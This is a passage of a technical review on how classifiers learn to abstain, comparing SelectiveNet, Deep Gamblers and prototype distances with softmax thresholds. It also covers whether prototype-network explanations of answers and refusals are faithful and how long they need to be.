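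When FERL does reject an image, it can report which attributes were unusual. It can report only attributes on its list, so it would never report the white band on the tail.

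## Direct comparisons with confidence thresholds set after training

A self-explainable network usually differs from an ordinary classifier in its layers, training and confidence score, so an advantage over a softmax threshold could come from any of the three. SelectiveNet learns when to abstain but does not explain its predictions, so comparing it with a softmax threshold shows what learning to abstain adds on its own.

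### How SelectiveNet learns to abstain

SelectiveNet passes an image through one shared body of layers, which feeds three outputs called heads. The prediction head gives the class probabilities. The selection head gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the network answers. The auxiliary head also predicts the class but is used only during training.

Training adjusts the prediction and selection heads to minimise

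selective risk + λ × max(0, target coverage − coverage)².

During training, each selection output counts as a fraction of an answer. Coverage is the average of these outputs, and selective risk is the average classification loss weighted by them. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ, the weight on the penalty for falling below the target coverage, to 32.

Suppose four images have classification losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0, and the selection head gives 1 to the first three and 0 to the last. The selective risk is 0.4/3 = 0.13 and coverage is 75%. With a coverage target of 85%, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32, for a total loss of 0.45. Raising the last selection output to 0.4 brings coverage to 85% and removes the penalty. The selective risk rises to 1.2/3.4 = 0.35, but the total loss falls to 0.35, so the network learns to answer just enough hard cases to come close to the target.

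The auxiliary head has an ordinary classification loss over every training image, which makes up half of the full training loss. Without this loss, the network would start ignoring part of the training set before it had learned basic features, and could end up ignoring the wrong images.

Geifman and El-Yaniv compare their approach to an exam with ten questions, one on each topic of a course, from which students choose five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who has to study all ten.

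### The gains over a softmax threshold

The baseline was an ordinary network with the same VGG-16 body and a threshold on its maximum softmax probability. The table lists the selective risk of both methods on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and photographs of cats and dogs.

| Coverage | CIFAR-10: softmax | SelectiveNet | House numbers: softmax | SelectiveNet | Cats and dogs: softmax | SelectiveNet |
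|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 1.39% | 1.40% | 1.91% | 1.62% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 0.89% | 0.82% | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.61% | 0.53% | 0.68% | 0.35% |

SelectiveNet had the lower risk in eight of these nine comparisons. The relative gains look larger than the absolute ones. On cats and dogs at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet roughly halved the risk, from about 27 errors to 14 on 4,000 answered images. On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, it made about 219 errors on 9,000 answered images, compared with 260 for the softmax threshold.

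Each figure for SelectiveNet comes from a network trained for that level of coverage, but a user who wants several levels may not need to train several networks. Geifman and El-Yaniv also moved the cut-off of each CIFAR-10 network to reach the other levels, and the network trained for 90% coverage had the lowest average risk of all at 85% and at 80%. It did clearly worse only at 70%, with a risk of 0.51%, against 0.32% for the network trained for that level and 0.42% for the softmax threshold.

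### A better classifier or better refusals

The comparison changes two things, because SelectiveNet's training affects both the classifier and the score that decides when to abstain. In 2022, researchers separated the two by keeping SelectiveNet's trained classifier, ignoring its selection head, and applying a threshold to the classifier's own softmax probabilities. This worked better than the selection head at every level of coverage and on every dataset they tested, with no extra computation. They concluded that SelectiveNet does well because its training produces a classifier that generalises better, not because the selection head picks better cases to refuse. Adding a loss term that favours concentrated class probabilities improved the results further.

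Geifman and El-Yaniv's visualizations of the learned features fit this conclusion. An ordinary network separated the classes fairly well even among the images it would refuse, while SelectiveNet left the classes mixed together among the images it refused. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that SelectiveNet saves capacity for the images it will classify, which would improve the classifier on those images regardless of which score was used to select them.

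Published results for a related method, Deep Gamblers, point the same way. As *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) describes, Deep Gamblers turns a task with C classes into one with C + 1, where the extra class means abstention. Its loss for one image is

−log(p + r/o),

where p is the probability of the correct class, r is the probability of abstaining and o is a chosen reward. If o = 2 and a hard image has p = 0.2, the loss is 1.61 when r is 0. Moving 0.6 of the probability from wrong classes to abstention lowers the loss to 0.69. Moving probability from the correct class to abstention would raise it.

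*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) introduces a third method, which also has an extra abstention class but uses the network's own predictions during training. It lists the error rates of all these methods on CIFAR-10, with those for the earlier methods copied from the original papers. The table gives them as errors per 10,000 test images.

| Method | Errors when answering everything | Errors left at 90% coverage | Errors among the 1,000 refused |
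|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, softmax threshold | 679 | 260 | 419 |
| Deep Gamblers | 612 | 197 | 415 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 605 | 174 | 431 |

After refusals, Deep Gamblers left 63 fewer errors than the softmax threshold, but its classifier had made 67 fewer to begin with. Its refusals caught about as many errors as the ordinary network's, which is slightly harder when there are fewer errors to catch. Self-Adaptive Training left 86 fewer errors than the softmax threshold, 74 because its classifier made fewer and only 12 because its refusals caught more. Differences in training between the original papers could also affect these numbers.

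A softmax threshold can refuse cases in the wrong order, and Rabanser explains why recalibrating the probabilities usually doesn't fix this. Suppose a network gives a wrong answer a confidence of 0.99 and a right one 0.95. If calibration lowers these to 0.90 and 0.80, the probabilities may be more realistic on average, but the threshold still refuses the right answer first. Rabanser proposes a post-hoc score that can change the order. It uses copies of the network saved during ordinary training and treats a case as unreliable if the copies disagree about its class. The score needs no change to the architecture or the loss, and Rabanser reports state-of-the-art results for it.

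### Benchmarks of abstention methods

Larger benchmarks have since compared many trained and post-hoc methods. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) tested them on convolutional networks and on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The test inputs included ordinary images, corrupted images, new kinds of a known class, and new classes. It scored the methods by the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage.

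None of the methods beat the maximum softmax probability across the whole range of failures. That score, or a version that averages several randomised passes through the network, was the best or close to it on every type of failure except new classes. Training with the Deep Gamblers loss seemed to improve the softmax scores on ordinary test images, which again suggests that such training helps by improving the classifier.

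*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared 18 methods and found that none was clearly best. In one set of results at 80% coverage, ten had error scores between 0.642 and 0.655, a range too narrow to choose between them.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) asked which properties of a trained network determine the best score for it. They used four collections of known images and three training methods, including Deep Gamblers and ConfidNet, which adds an output for confidence. They sorted the foreign images into near, middle and far groups by similarity to the known ones.

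For catching errors on known classes, simple scores based on the class probabilities did best on both convolutional networks and transformers. For foreign images, the best score depended on the network. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best when the foreign images were similar to the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less similar. On transformers, the best scores measured how much of an image's features fell outside the usual patterns of the training data.

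Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to neural collapse. As training continues, the features of each class tend to contract around their average, the averages spread out evenly, and the weights of the final layer line up with them. Scores that use prototypes or class boundaries did relatively well on networks with more collapse. Using one type of convolutional network, they trained a simple model to recommend scores based on eight measurements of collapse, then applied the model to another type. Its recommendations reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55–80% compared with always using the best single score, and required no foreign images from the new network's tests.

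Most prototype networks come with one fixed score, which the designer chooses before seeing the features. This matters if the best score depends on those features.

Trained abstention has also spread to other kinds of data. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AbstainGNN*, applied it to graphs, such as molecules described by their atoms and bonds. Their network has a class output and a separate abstention function, and it answers only if the latter reaches a threshold. They proved an upper limit on the combined penalty for errors and refusals on new graphs. The limit becomes lower as the graphs of each class cluster more tightly in the feature space, so they added a loss term that pulls each graph towards the average of its class:

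classification loss + λ × weighted squared distances to the class averages.

AbstainGNN first trains the classifier, then adjusts the abstention function to match it. On five datasets, it had a lower risk than existing abstention methods at the same rejection rates. The largest improvement was an average relative reduction in risk of 16.8% on MUTAG, but this dataset has only 188 molecules, so a few errors can change the result considerably.

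AbstainGNN's design has the same ambiguity as SelectiveNet's, because the tighter classes could improve the classifier even if the abstention function contributes nothing. Testing a softmax threshold on AbstainGNN's own classifier would show how much each contributes. The proof also assumes that new graphs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover unseen classes.

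### Prototype distance and softmax on the same features

Softmax thresholds are weakest on classes absent from training, which is where prototype distances should help most. The cleanest way to compare them is to calculate softmax confidence and prototype distance from the same trained features.

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, made this comparison for encrypted internet traffic. Their network identifies the application behind a connection from the size, direction and timing of its data packets. They held out three applications, including Microsoft Teams, and compared four rules for refusing their traffic. The table gives averages over 15 training runs with different random seeds.

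| Rule | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the nearest prototype | 0.929 | 35.9% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.855 | 55.9% |
| Energy score | 0.896 | 36.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 | 32.8% |

The prototypes are class averages, and Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how the features vary together. In the text, Sharma and colleagues give rates of 34% for prototypes and 61% for softmax, and describe the first as roughly half the second. In the table of 15 runs, the reduction is smaller, about 36%.

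The energy score changes the interpretation more. It is a post-hoc score without prototypes, calculated from the raw class scores s as

log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …).

Unlike the softmax, the energy score keeps the overall level of the raw scores. Raw scores of −5, −5 and 0 give the same top softmax probability as −8, −8 and −3, but their energy scores are 0.01 and −2.99. On the traffic data, the energy score and the prototype rule accepted nearly the same number of unknown connections. Much of the prototype rule's improvement in FPR95 may therefore come from dropping the softmax rather than from measuring distance, although the rule kept a small lead in AUROC.

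Sharma and colleagues had expected the improvement to come from their training, which pulled connections of the same class together and pushed different classes apart. They tested this, as planned in advance, by removing all the loss terms designed to have that effect. Refusal improved without those terms. The prototype rule's AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.949 and its FPR95 fell from 34.1% to 25.2%, so they rejected their first explanation.

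They propose that spreading the known classes apart fills more of the feature space, so an unknown application is more likely to land near one of them. Negroni and colleagues gave a similar explanation when adding prototypes made their speech network worse at refusing unseen generators. Across five versions of the traffic network, class separation correlated with AUROC at −0.88. But there were only five versions, they also differed in other ways, and the correlations were of borderline statistical significance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a contrary experiment by Harun and colleagues, who controlled the degree of neural collapse and found that more collapse improved the detection of foreign inputs. Whether compact, well-separated classes help or hurt refusal remains unsettled.

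*Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (Clark, Guan and Liao, 2026) shows that the better score can change even when the method stays the same. The study covers apps that route other people's internet traffic through a user's phone. Its classifier identifies the company behind such an app from the structure of the app's code. The classifier is a linear model, not a neural network, but it requires the same choice of score. The foreign inputs were 4,887 apps from the Google Play store.

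| Score | AUROC, eight companies | FPR95 | AUROC, four companies | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.982 | 5.2% | 0.889 | 47.4% |
| Similarity to the nearest class average | 0.919 | 42.9% | 0.965 | 24.5% |
| One-class model for each company | 0.922 | 59.3% | 0.970 | 17.4% |

A one-class model learns the region occupied by a single class. With eight companies, the maximum class probability was by far the best score, but with four it was the worst. Adding companies changed both the number of classes and the variety of the training apps, so the table can't show which change caused the reversal.

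Clark and colleagues also trained a ninth class on 996 ordinary apps, which is one way to build refusal into a classifier. This did not help, as the model assigned 18.5% of the Play apps to a company. Adding a confidence threshold that kept 95% of the proxy apps lowered this to 7.3%, still above the eight-class model's 5.2%.

Even accepting 5.2% of ordinary apps may be too many for practical use. If one app in 1,000 contains proxy code, then out of 100,000 apps the model would accept 95 of the 100 with proxy code and about 5,200 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of its answers would be right.

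Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSAJEV*, found a more consistent advantage for distance. They classified aerial photographs with a small language model that also processes images. The model receives a photograph and a list of classes labelled with letters, and its usual output layer scores the letters. Chen and colleagues made a prototype for each class by averaging the features just before that layer over 16 reference photographs. The table compares Mahalanobis distance to these prototypes with the maximum softmax probability of the letters. The unseen classes always came from the same collection as the known ones.

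| Known and unseen classes | Training of the output layer | Softmax: AUROC | FPR95 | Distance: AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 7 | On the known classes | 0.764 | 67.3% | 0.943 | 29.0% |
| 20 and 10 | On the known classes | 0.963 | 11.8% | 0.994 | 2.5% |
| 14 and 7 | On another collection | 0.385 | 100% | 0.915 | 46.7% |
| 20 and 10 | On another collection | 0.732 | 92.1% | 0.987 | 6.3% |

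The last two rows unfairly favour the prototypes. The output layer had not learned these lists of classes, and in the third row it classified only 27.4% of the known photographs correctly, while the prototypes were based on labelled examples of every known class. The first two rows are a fair comparison of scores, and distance still reduced false acceptance by more than half. But the prototypes required no training and can be added to a finished network, so they are also a post-hoc method.

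In *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) combined distances to the class averages with the softmax in a single score. The score is high when both confidently support the same animals. They tested it on photographs of African and Swedish animals, using unseen species chosen to look like known ones. They computed all the scores from a single backbone, which they kept fixed while training the final layers.

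The combined score had a lower FPR95 than the maximum softmax probability for both the African animals (14.9% against 19.2%) and the Swedish ones (16.7% against 28.9%). Other scores were less consistent. One that uses the nearest training examples had the lowest FPR95 for the Swedish animals, at 8.8%, but was worse than softmax for the African ones, at 28.7%. Many of the "unseen" species were probably in the backbone's training data, because its designers trained that family of networks on a very large collection of plants and animals. This could make the new species easier to separate than they would be for a network that had never been trained on them.

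### Which self-explainable designs faced such a test

Few self-explainable networks have been compared this directly with a post-hoc baseline. The table groups the main designs by what they shared with that baseline.

| Shared with the baseline | Designs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained features or concept scores | Balanced prototype layouts, FERL, prototypes as lists of concepts | Baseline usually as good or better |
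| The same type of backbone, trained separately | PB&J, MGProto | Designers report an advantage for prototypes |
| Less than that: a separate ordinary network with further differences | Student with whole-image prototypes, ProtoDistVAE, conceptual safeguard | Mixed |
| No ordinary threshold tested on the same refusals | A3SOM, IRSOM, PIP-Net, Prob-PSENN, the network for synthetic speech | Unknown |

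The first group tests only the score. The second tests the whole design but does not show whether the gain comes from better features or a better score.

Two experiments compared different training methods using the same score. In the traffic study, prototypes worked better without the training intended for them. On images of colon tissue, Sharma and Mourya's distance ratio likewise reached its highest AUROC on an ordinary classifier. ProtoAttend's confidence score, however, was useless until the network was trained to rely on the examples it chose. Simple distances may therefore work well on the features of an ordinary network, while a more unusual score may need training designed for it.

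### What a fair test would require

The re-analysis of SelectiveNet suggests a way to separate the two effects. A researcher would train an ordinary network and a self-explainable one with the same backbone, then apply the same scores to both. The table gives invented FPR95 values for such a test.

| | Softmax threshold | Prototype distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40% | 25% |
| Prototype network | 36% | 24% |

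The prototype network's distance does 16 percentage points better than the ordinary network's softmax threshold, but adding distances to the ordinary network gains 15 of those points. Comparing only the first two methods would therefore credit the architecture with too much. It would have contributed almost nothing to the refusals, though it might still be worth having for its explanations.

Both networks would need the same training data, pretraining and tuning effort. The backbone should not have learned from the unseen classes, which Hase and colleagues ensured by training from random weights. The split between training and test data also matters. In the traffic study, the same network had an average F1 score of 0.992 when connections from one recording could appear in both sets, and 0.567 when they could not. If the known test inputs are near-copies of the training data, refusing everything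 else becomes too easy.

Cut-offs should come from validation data, meaning known inputs that neither network trained on. When Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for 75% coverage by setting the softmax threshold on the training images, the network answered only 64% of the test images. SelectiveNet, with its standard cut-off of 0.5, answered 80%. Comparing the two networks' errors would have been meaningless because their coverages differed so much.

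The validation inputs don't need labels for this purpose, only enough of them. With n inputs, the true coverage lies within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the target with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 95% certainty, 1,000 inputs guarantee a margin of 4.3 percentage points and 5,000 guarantee 1.9. The researcher would then compare selective risk at the same measured coverage.

The foreign inputs should include both unrelated images and unseen classes that resemble the known ones. The evaluation should hold out several classes in turn, because results from a single held-out class can be misleading. When Clark and colleagues trained a detector of proxy apps without one company at a time, it found between 0.5% and 53% of the missing company's apps, depending on the company.

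Both networks also need several training runs. In the traffic study, the FPR95 of the prototype rule had a standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points between runs, more than half the average difference between that rule and softmax. Five runs, a common choice, may be too few for a formal test. Sharma and colleagues note that the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired results, can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, even if one method does better in all five. With eight pairs it can reach 0.0078.

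Finally, evaluations should measure errors and novelty detection separately, using selective risk for errors and AUROC or FPR95 for novelty. In the benchmarks, different scores worked best for the two tasks, so a combined measure can hide how well a method does on one task if it does poorly on the other. In Chen and colleagues' third test, for example, no method scored above 0.27 on a measure that combines correct classification with correct refusal, because the classifier recognised so few known photographs. Yet the distance score separated known from unseen classes with an AUROC of 0.915.

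## Whether explanations of answers and refusals can be trusted

If a self-explainable network abstains no more accurately than an ordinary classifier with a well-chosen score, its explanations are the reason to build it. An explanation can be unfaithful, meaning it misdescribes the network's computation, for instance by pointing to a bird's head when the network responded to something else. A faithful explanation can still leave out so much that it would fit a different answer equally well. Even a faithful explanation that rules out other answers may be too long or technical to help anyone.

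Refusals are harder to explain than answers. When a gull classifier names a species, a person can compare the matching prototype with the photograph, but there is little to compare when it refuses because no prototype matched. That explanation would be the same for a new species, a blurred photograph or a lorry. It also doesn't show how close any part came to matching, or what would have changed the outcome.

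### Matches that only the network sees

ProtoPNet's explanations rely on the assumption that two image patches with similar features also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in both directions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They trained ProtoPNets on 200 bird species with three feature extractors.

For the first test, Hoffmann and colleagues took a photograph in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would weaken this match and create a strong one elsewhere. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for people to see. In one example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the real head. They used only photographs that the network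 classified correctly before and after the change, so nobody could tell from the answer that the explanation had become absurd.

The second test involved no attacker. The researchers compressed the training photographs of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, a difference that could arise if photographs came from different sources. They then gave the network compressed and original versions of new photographs of those species. People can barely tell the versions apart, but the similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower for the originals. The network had learned to use compression traces as evidence for a species, but the explanation showed only a part of a bird.

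A network that abstains when similarities are low might refuse such an original photograph. Its explanation would be that no part of the bird resembled what it had learned, even though only the file format had changed.

To address this problem, Hoffmann and colleagues trained the networks on altered images, which made the explanations more robust but reduced accuracy. They urge caution, especially in medicine. Anyone can see that a bird's head is not on its stomach, but a similar mistake on a scan may go unnoticed.

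In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek attacked the network itself by manipulating prototypes and planting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change the network's answer. They argue that visual matches can give people a false sense of security about such a network.

### Whether the displayed prototypes settle the answer

ProtoPNet usually displays only the prototypes with the highest similarities. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use an invented penguin classifier to show why these may not be enough to explain a prediction. The last two columns of the table give the similarities for two photographs and the resulting class scores.

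| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Score for emperor | | | 47 | 137 |
| Score for royal | | | 115 | 115 |

If the network displays only the strongest match, both photographs get the explanation "royal's beak, similarity 8", even though the network classifies the first as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor.

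The fix is to add prototypes to the explanation, from most to least similar, until no other class could win. Every omitted prototype then has a similarity between zero and the lowest one shown. For the first photograph, if only the royal's beak is shown, the other similarities could be as high as 8, which is enough for the emperor to win. Adding the neck patch limits the rest to 3. In the worst case, the emperor then scores 81 and the royal 95, so these two prototypes guarantee the answer. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor, but the explanation needs it because its low similarity is part of why the royal won.

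Soria and colleagues applied this method to ProtoPNets trained on seven image collections. The average explanation needed about 9 prototypes for handwritten digits, 25 for cars, 78 for pets and 239 for birds. Ten prototypes were enough on average only for the digits, so they conclude that nearly all the usual ProtoPNet explanations are misleading for these networks. However, the calculation allows any combination of similarities within the limits, including some that no photograph would produce, so real images may need fewer prototypes.

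A second version of the method also uses the distances between prototypes. If an image patch is 1 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 away from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. The algorithm adds pairs of patches and prototypes until they guarantee the answer, then removes every pair the guarantee doesn't need. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average explanation from 41 prototypes to about nine pairs. On bird images, correct answers still needed 671 pairs on average, and wrong answers needed all 98,000. Soria and colleagues see these lengths as a finding about prototype networks, not a flaw in their method.

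Wrong answers also needed longer explanations with the simpler method. For cars, they averaged 141 prototypes, compared with 12 for correct answers. Soria and colleagues suggest that length could measure uncertainty, so it could be used as a score for abstention. But an answer with a narrow lead over the next class takes more prototypes to guarantee, so length may add little to a threshold on that lead. They didn't compare length with such a threshold.

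### Why refusals need longer explanations

Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to PIP-Net and several other prototype networks in *Beyond L2*. PIP-Net's answers are easier to guarantee because its presence scores can't exceed 1 and none of its weights is negative, which limits how high a rival class can score.

In the invented beagle and pug classifier, for example, the ear and muzzle prototypes give the beagle class 4.3 points for the beagle on a lawn. The only prototype that counts towards "pug", the flat black face, has a weight of 4, so the pug class can't score more than 4. The ear and muzzle are therefore enough to guarantee the answer.

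The table shows the average number of prototypes that three real networks needed. The figures for PIP-Net come from whichever of two methods gave the shorter explanations.

| Images | ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 199 | 257 | 103 |
| Pets | 99 | 63 | 30 |
| Birds | 314 | 95 | 18 |

Soria and colleagues calculated these explanations for answers only. The same reasoning would make explanations of refusals much longer, because an answer can rest on a few parts that are present, while a refusal depends on the absence of almost every part that counts towards a class. Suppose the invented classifier needs at least 1.8 points to answer "beagle" and 2 to answer "pug", and it refuses the photograph of a car. If the explanation left out the drooping ear, that prototype could be fully present and add 3 points, enough for "beagle". The muzzle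 could add 2 points and the flat face 4, so the explanation has to include the near-absence of all three. The real pet classifier has about 172 prototypes that count towards a class.

### How rarely medical studies test faithfulness

Few researchers check whether their networks' explanations are faithful, even in medicine. In their November 2026 survey, Le and colleagues found that 26 of 101 medical prototype studies give explicit explanations based on image parts or earlier cases, and that only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful.

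Le and colleagues chose the 101 studies from 486, mainly for new prototype designs, so they are not a random sample. Many studies that apply an existing network to a new organ or type of scan were left out. Many of the 101 also use prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as learning from a few labelled scans. The low share of studies with explicit explanations is therefore less worrying than how few of those explanations anyone tested.

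### The smallest change that would have led to an answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome, which avoids the long list of absences. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) developed counterfactuals for refusals. For LVQ with relative similarity, the algorithm looks for the smallest change that raises the score to the cut-off. It measures a change by adding up the absolute changes to all the features, which favours explanations that involve few features.

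Suppose a model classifies tumours from the levels of two hormones. The benign prototype has a level of 10 for hormone A and 20 for hormone B, the malignant one has 25 and 20, and the model answers if relative similarity is at least 0.6. A new patient has levels of 15 and 26. The squared distance is 5² + 6² = 61 to the benign prototype and 10² + 6² = 136 to the malignant one. The score is

(136 − 61)/(136 + 61) = 0.38,

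so the model refuses. The table lists three changes that would each raise the score to exactly 0.6.

| Change | Size of the change | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hormone A from 15 to 13 | 2 | Benign |
| Hormone B from 26 to 20 | 6 | Benign |
| Hormone A from 15 to 22 | 7 | Malignant |

The algorithm finds the smallest change for each prototype and keeps the smallest overall. Changing both hormones cannot bring the total change below 2, so the explanation is: "If hormone A had been 13 instead of 15, the model would have answered 'benign'." A related explanation, the semifactual, describes a change that would not have been enough: "Even if hormone A had been 14, the model would still have refused."

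The smallest change doesn't always identify the cause of a refusal. Suppose the patient's true level of hormone B was 20, but the laboratory mistakenly reported 26. With the true level, the score would have been 75/125 = 0.6, and the model would have answered. The error in hormone B caused the refusal, but the counterfactual changes only hormone A.

Artelt and colleagues tested how often counterfactuals miss the cause of a refusal. They added noise to 30% of the features in three medical datasets and one wine dataset, and explained only the refusals that the noise had caused. The counterfactuals included 96–100% of the noisy features on average for refusals based on relative similarity, but only 45–72% for refusals based on a cut-off on the distance to the boundary between classes.

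False alarms don't lower these percentages, so a counterfactual that changed every feature would score 100%. On breast cancer data with 30 features, the counterfactuals for relative similarity changed about 13 of them on average. Artelt and colleagues note that a user study is still needed to find out whether such explanations help people.

Counterfactuals work better for named measurements than for photographs. For an image network, the smallest change that turns a refusal into an answer may be invisible noise, like the noise that made a network locate a bird's head at its stomach. A counterfactual for a concept network could instead change the concepts, as in "If the wing had been red, the network would have answered."

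### Explaining a refusal from outside

Another method works with any abstaining model because it needs only the model's outputs. In *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022) create many slightly altered copies of a refused input and record which ones the model also refuses. They then train a small decision tree to predict these refusals. The explanation is either a list of the features that matter most in the tree or a counterfactual calculated from it.

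Artelt and colleagues used the same four datasets and the same kind of noise, with three types of classifier. The explanations were short but unreliable. The lists contained about one to five features on average and recovered 18–58% of the disturbed ones. The counterfactuals usually changed about one feature and recovered 4–50%. Artelt and colleagues attribute this partly to the preference for short explanations and partly to trees that were not sensitive enough to the disturbed features. In one combination of classifier and data, the tree correctly predicted that the model would refuse the original input in only 31% of cases.

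The LVQ counterfactuals recovered more, but they were longer and came from different models with different rules for refusing, so the gap doesn't show how much access to the model's formula helps. A separate tree would also bring back the approximation that self-explainable networks are meant to avoid.

### Reasons that guarantee a refusal

For simple models, a refusal can have a short explanation that is guaranteed to be sufficient. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) presents a method for linear models with two classes. Such a model adds up weighted features and refuses when the total lies between two cut-offs. The explanation is the smallest set of features whose values guarantee a refusal, whatever values the other features take within their normal range.

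Suppose a spam filter has three features between 0 and 1: sales language, how familiar the sender is, and links. The score is

4 × sales language − 4 × familiarity + links,

and the filter refuses between −1.5 and 1.5. An email with values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.2. With the first two values fixed, their contributions cancel and the score stays between 0 and 1 for any number of links. With only the sales language fixed, it could be anywhere from −2 to 3. The shortest sufficient explanation is therefore the sales language together with the familiar sender. A person can see that two strong pieces of evidence point in opposite directions, which a low confidence score would not reveal.

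A program finds the smallest set of features that, when fixed, keeps both the highest and lowest possible scores in the refusal zone. Fernandes and Rocha tested it on ten datasets, five of which appear in the table.

| Data | Features | Average needed for an answer | Average needed for a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Spam | 57 | 28.2 | 44.0 |
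| Forest cover | 54 | 20.1 | 43.6 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 784 | 253 | 533 |

Explanations of refusals needed more features than explanations of answers on seven of the ten datasets. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that this is because the score for a refusal has to stay within two limits, while the score for an answer has only one. In their example of a refused digit, the explanation contained 417 of the 784 pixels, some outside the pen strokes. An explanation this long is hard to read, even though it may be the shortest sufficient one.

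Anchors, a popular method that samples similar inputs, needed an average of only 2.2 features to explain refused emails, but it doesn't guarantee that its explanations are correct. An older method that guarantees correct explanations, but not the smallest ones, usually needed more features. On heart disease, however, it needed 6.6 for refusals, fewer than the supposed minimum of 6.8. That should be impossible if both methods explained the same cases correctly, so this comparison probably contains an error.

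Some concept networks for two classes also end in a linear model, so the method could explain their refusals in terms of named concepts. It would explain only the final step, so if the detector wrongly identified a red wing, the explanation would not reveal the error.

### Whether built-in abstention is easier to explain

In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, the philosopher Schuster (2024) compares abstaining models with people who suspend judgement. She distinguishes models in which engineers attach abstention to a classifier from models in which abstention is merged into it, and argues that one type is better at abstaining autonomously and at explaining why it abstained.

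Merging abstention into the model seems to give the model more autonomy, because training can then shape abstention directly, while a person usually chooses the cut-off for an attached rule. It is less clear that merging makes abstention easier to explain. The table groups several models by where abstention happens and whether a person can interpret the quantities that trigger it.

| | Readable quantities | Unreadable quantities |
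|---|---|---|
| Attached | LVQ with relative similarity, A3SOM | Ordinary classifier with a softmax threshold |
| Merged | FERL, deferring concept bottleneck | SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers |

Both rows contain models that can explain a refusal, such as A3SOM with its map, and models that can't, such as SelectiveNet. The ability to explain a refusal therefore seems to depend more on having readable quantities than on how engineers add abstention.

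Schuster also separates outliers from ambiguous cases, and treats this distinction as independent of the first. It matters for explanations because an outlier may need an expert to identify something new, while an ambiguous case may need one more measurement. Merging doesn't guarantee this distinction either, since SelectiveNet has a single output for both, though A3SOM has a separate rule for each.

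### Refusing because the explanation is poor

A model can also abstain because it has no good explanation for its answer. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called REX, which trains a separate classifier to recognise poor explanations from examples rated by people or simulated users. The classifier's inputs are the importance of each feature in the explanation and automatic estimates of whether the explanation is faithful to the model and whether the explainer would produce a similar one again. REX withholds both the answer and the explanation if the predicted quality is too low.

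In tests with simulated ratings on five datasets, REX separated good explanations from poor ones with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.99. These tests favoured REX, because the two automatic measurements it uses also helped determine which explanations counted as poor. They still show that a model's confidence can be a bad guide to the quality of its explanations. On sleep data, a confidence-based score had an AUROC of 0.24, so poor explanations usually came with more confident answers than good ones did.

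The researchers also had five people rate each of 1,050 explanations. A model estimated the probability that a football shot would score, and the explanations used arrows to show how features such as the distance to the goal had affected the estimate.

| Score used to refuse | AUROC for poor explanations |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| Model's confidence | 0.46 |
| Similarity of the shot to the training data | 0.39 |

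REX was better than the usual scores for abstention but still ranked a poor explanation above a good one in about 36% of pairs. Stradiotti and colleagues had removed explanations on which raters disagreed strongly, which probably made the task easier.

People's ratings measure whether an explanation looks right, not whether it is faithful. In the JPEG experiment, a picture of a bird's head would have looked convincing, but an accurate explanation based on compression traces would have looked strange. A system trained only on ratings might learn to withhold the accurate explanation, which is a good reason to include an automatic test of faithfulness.

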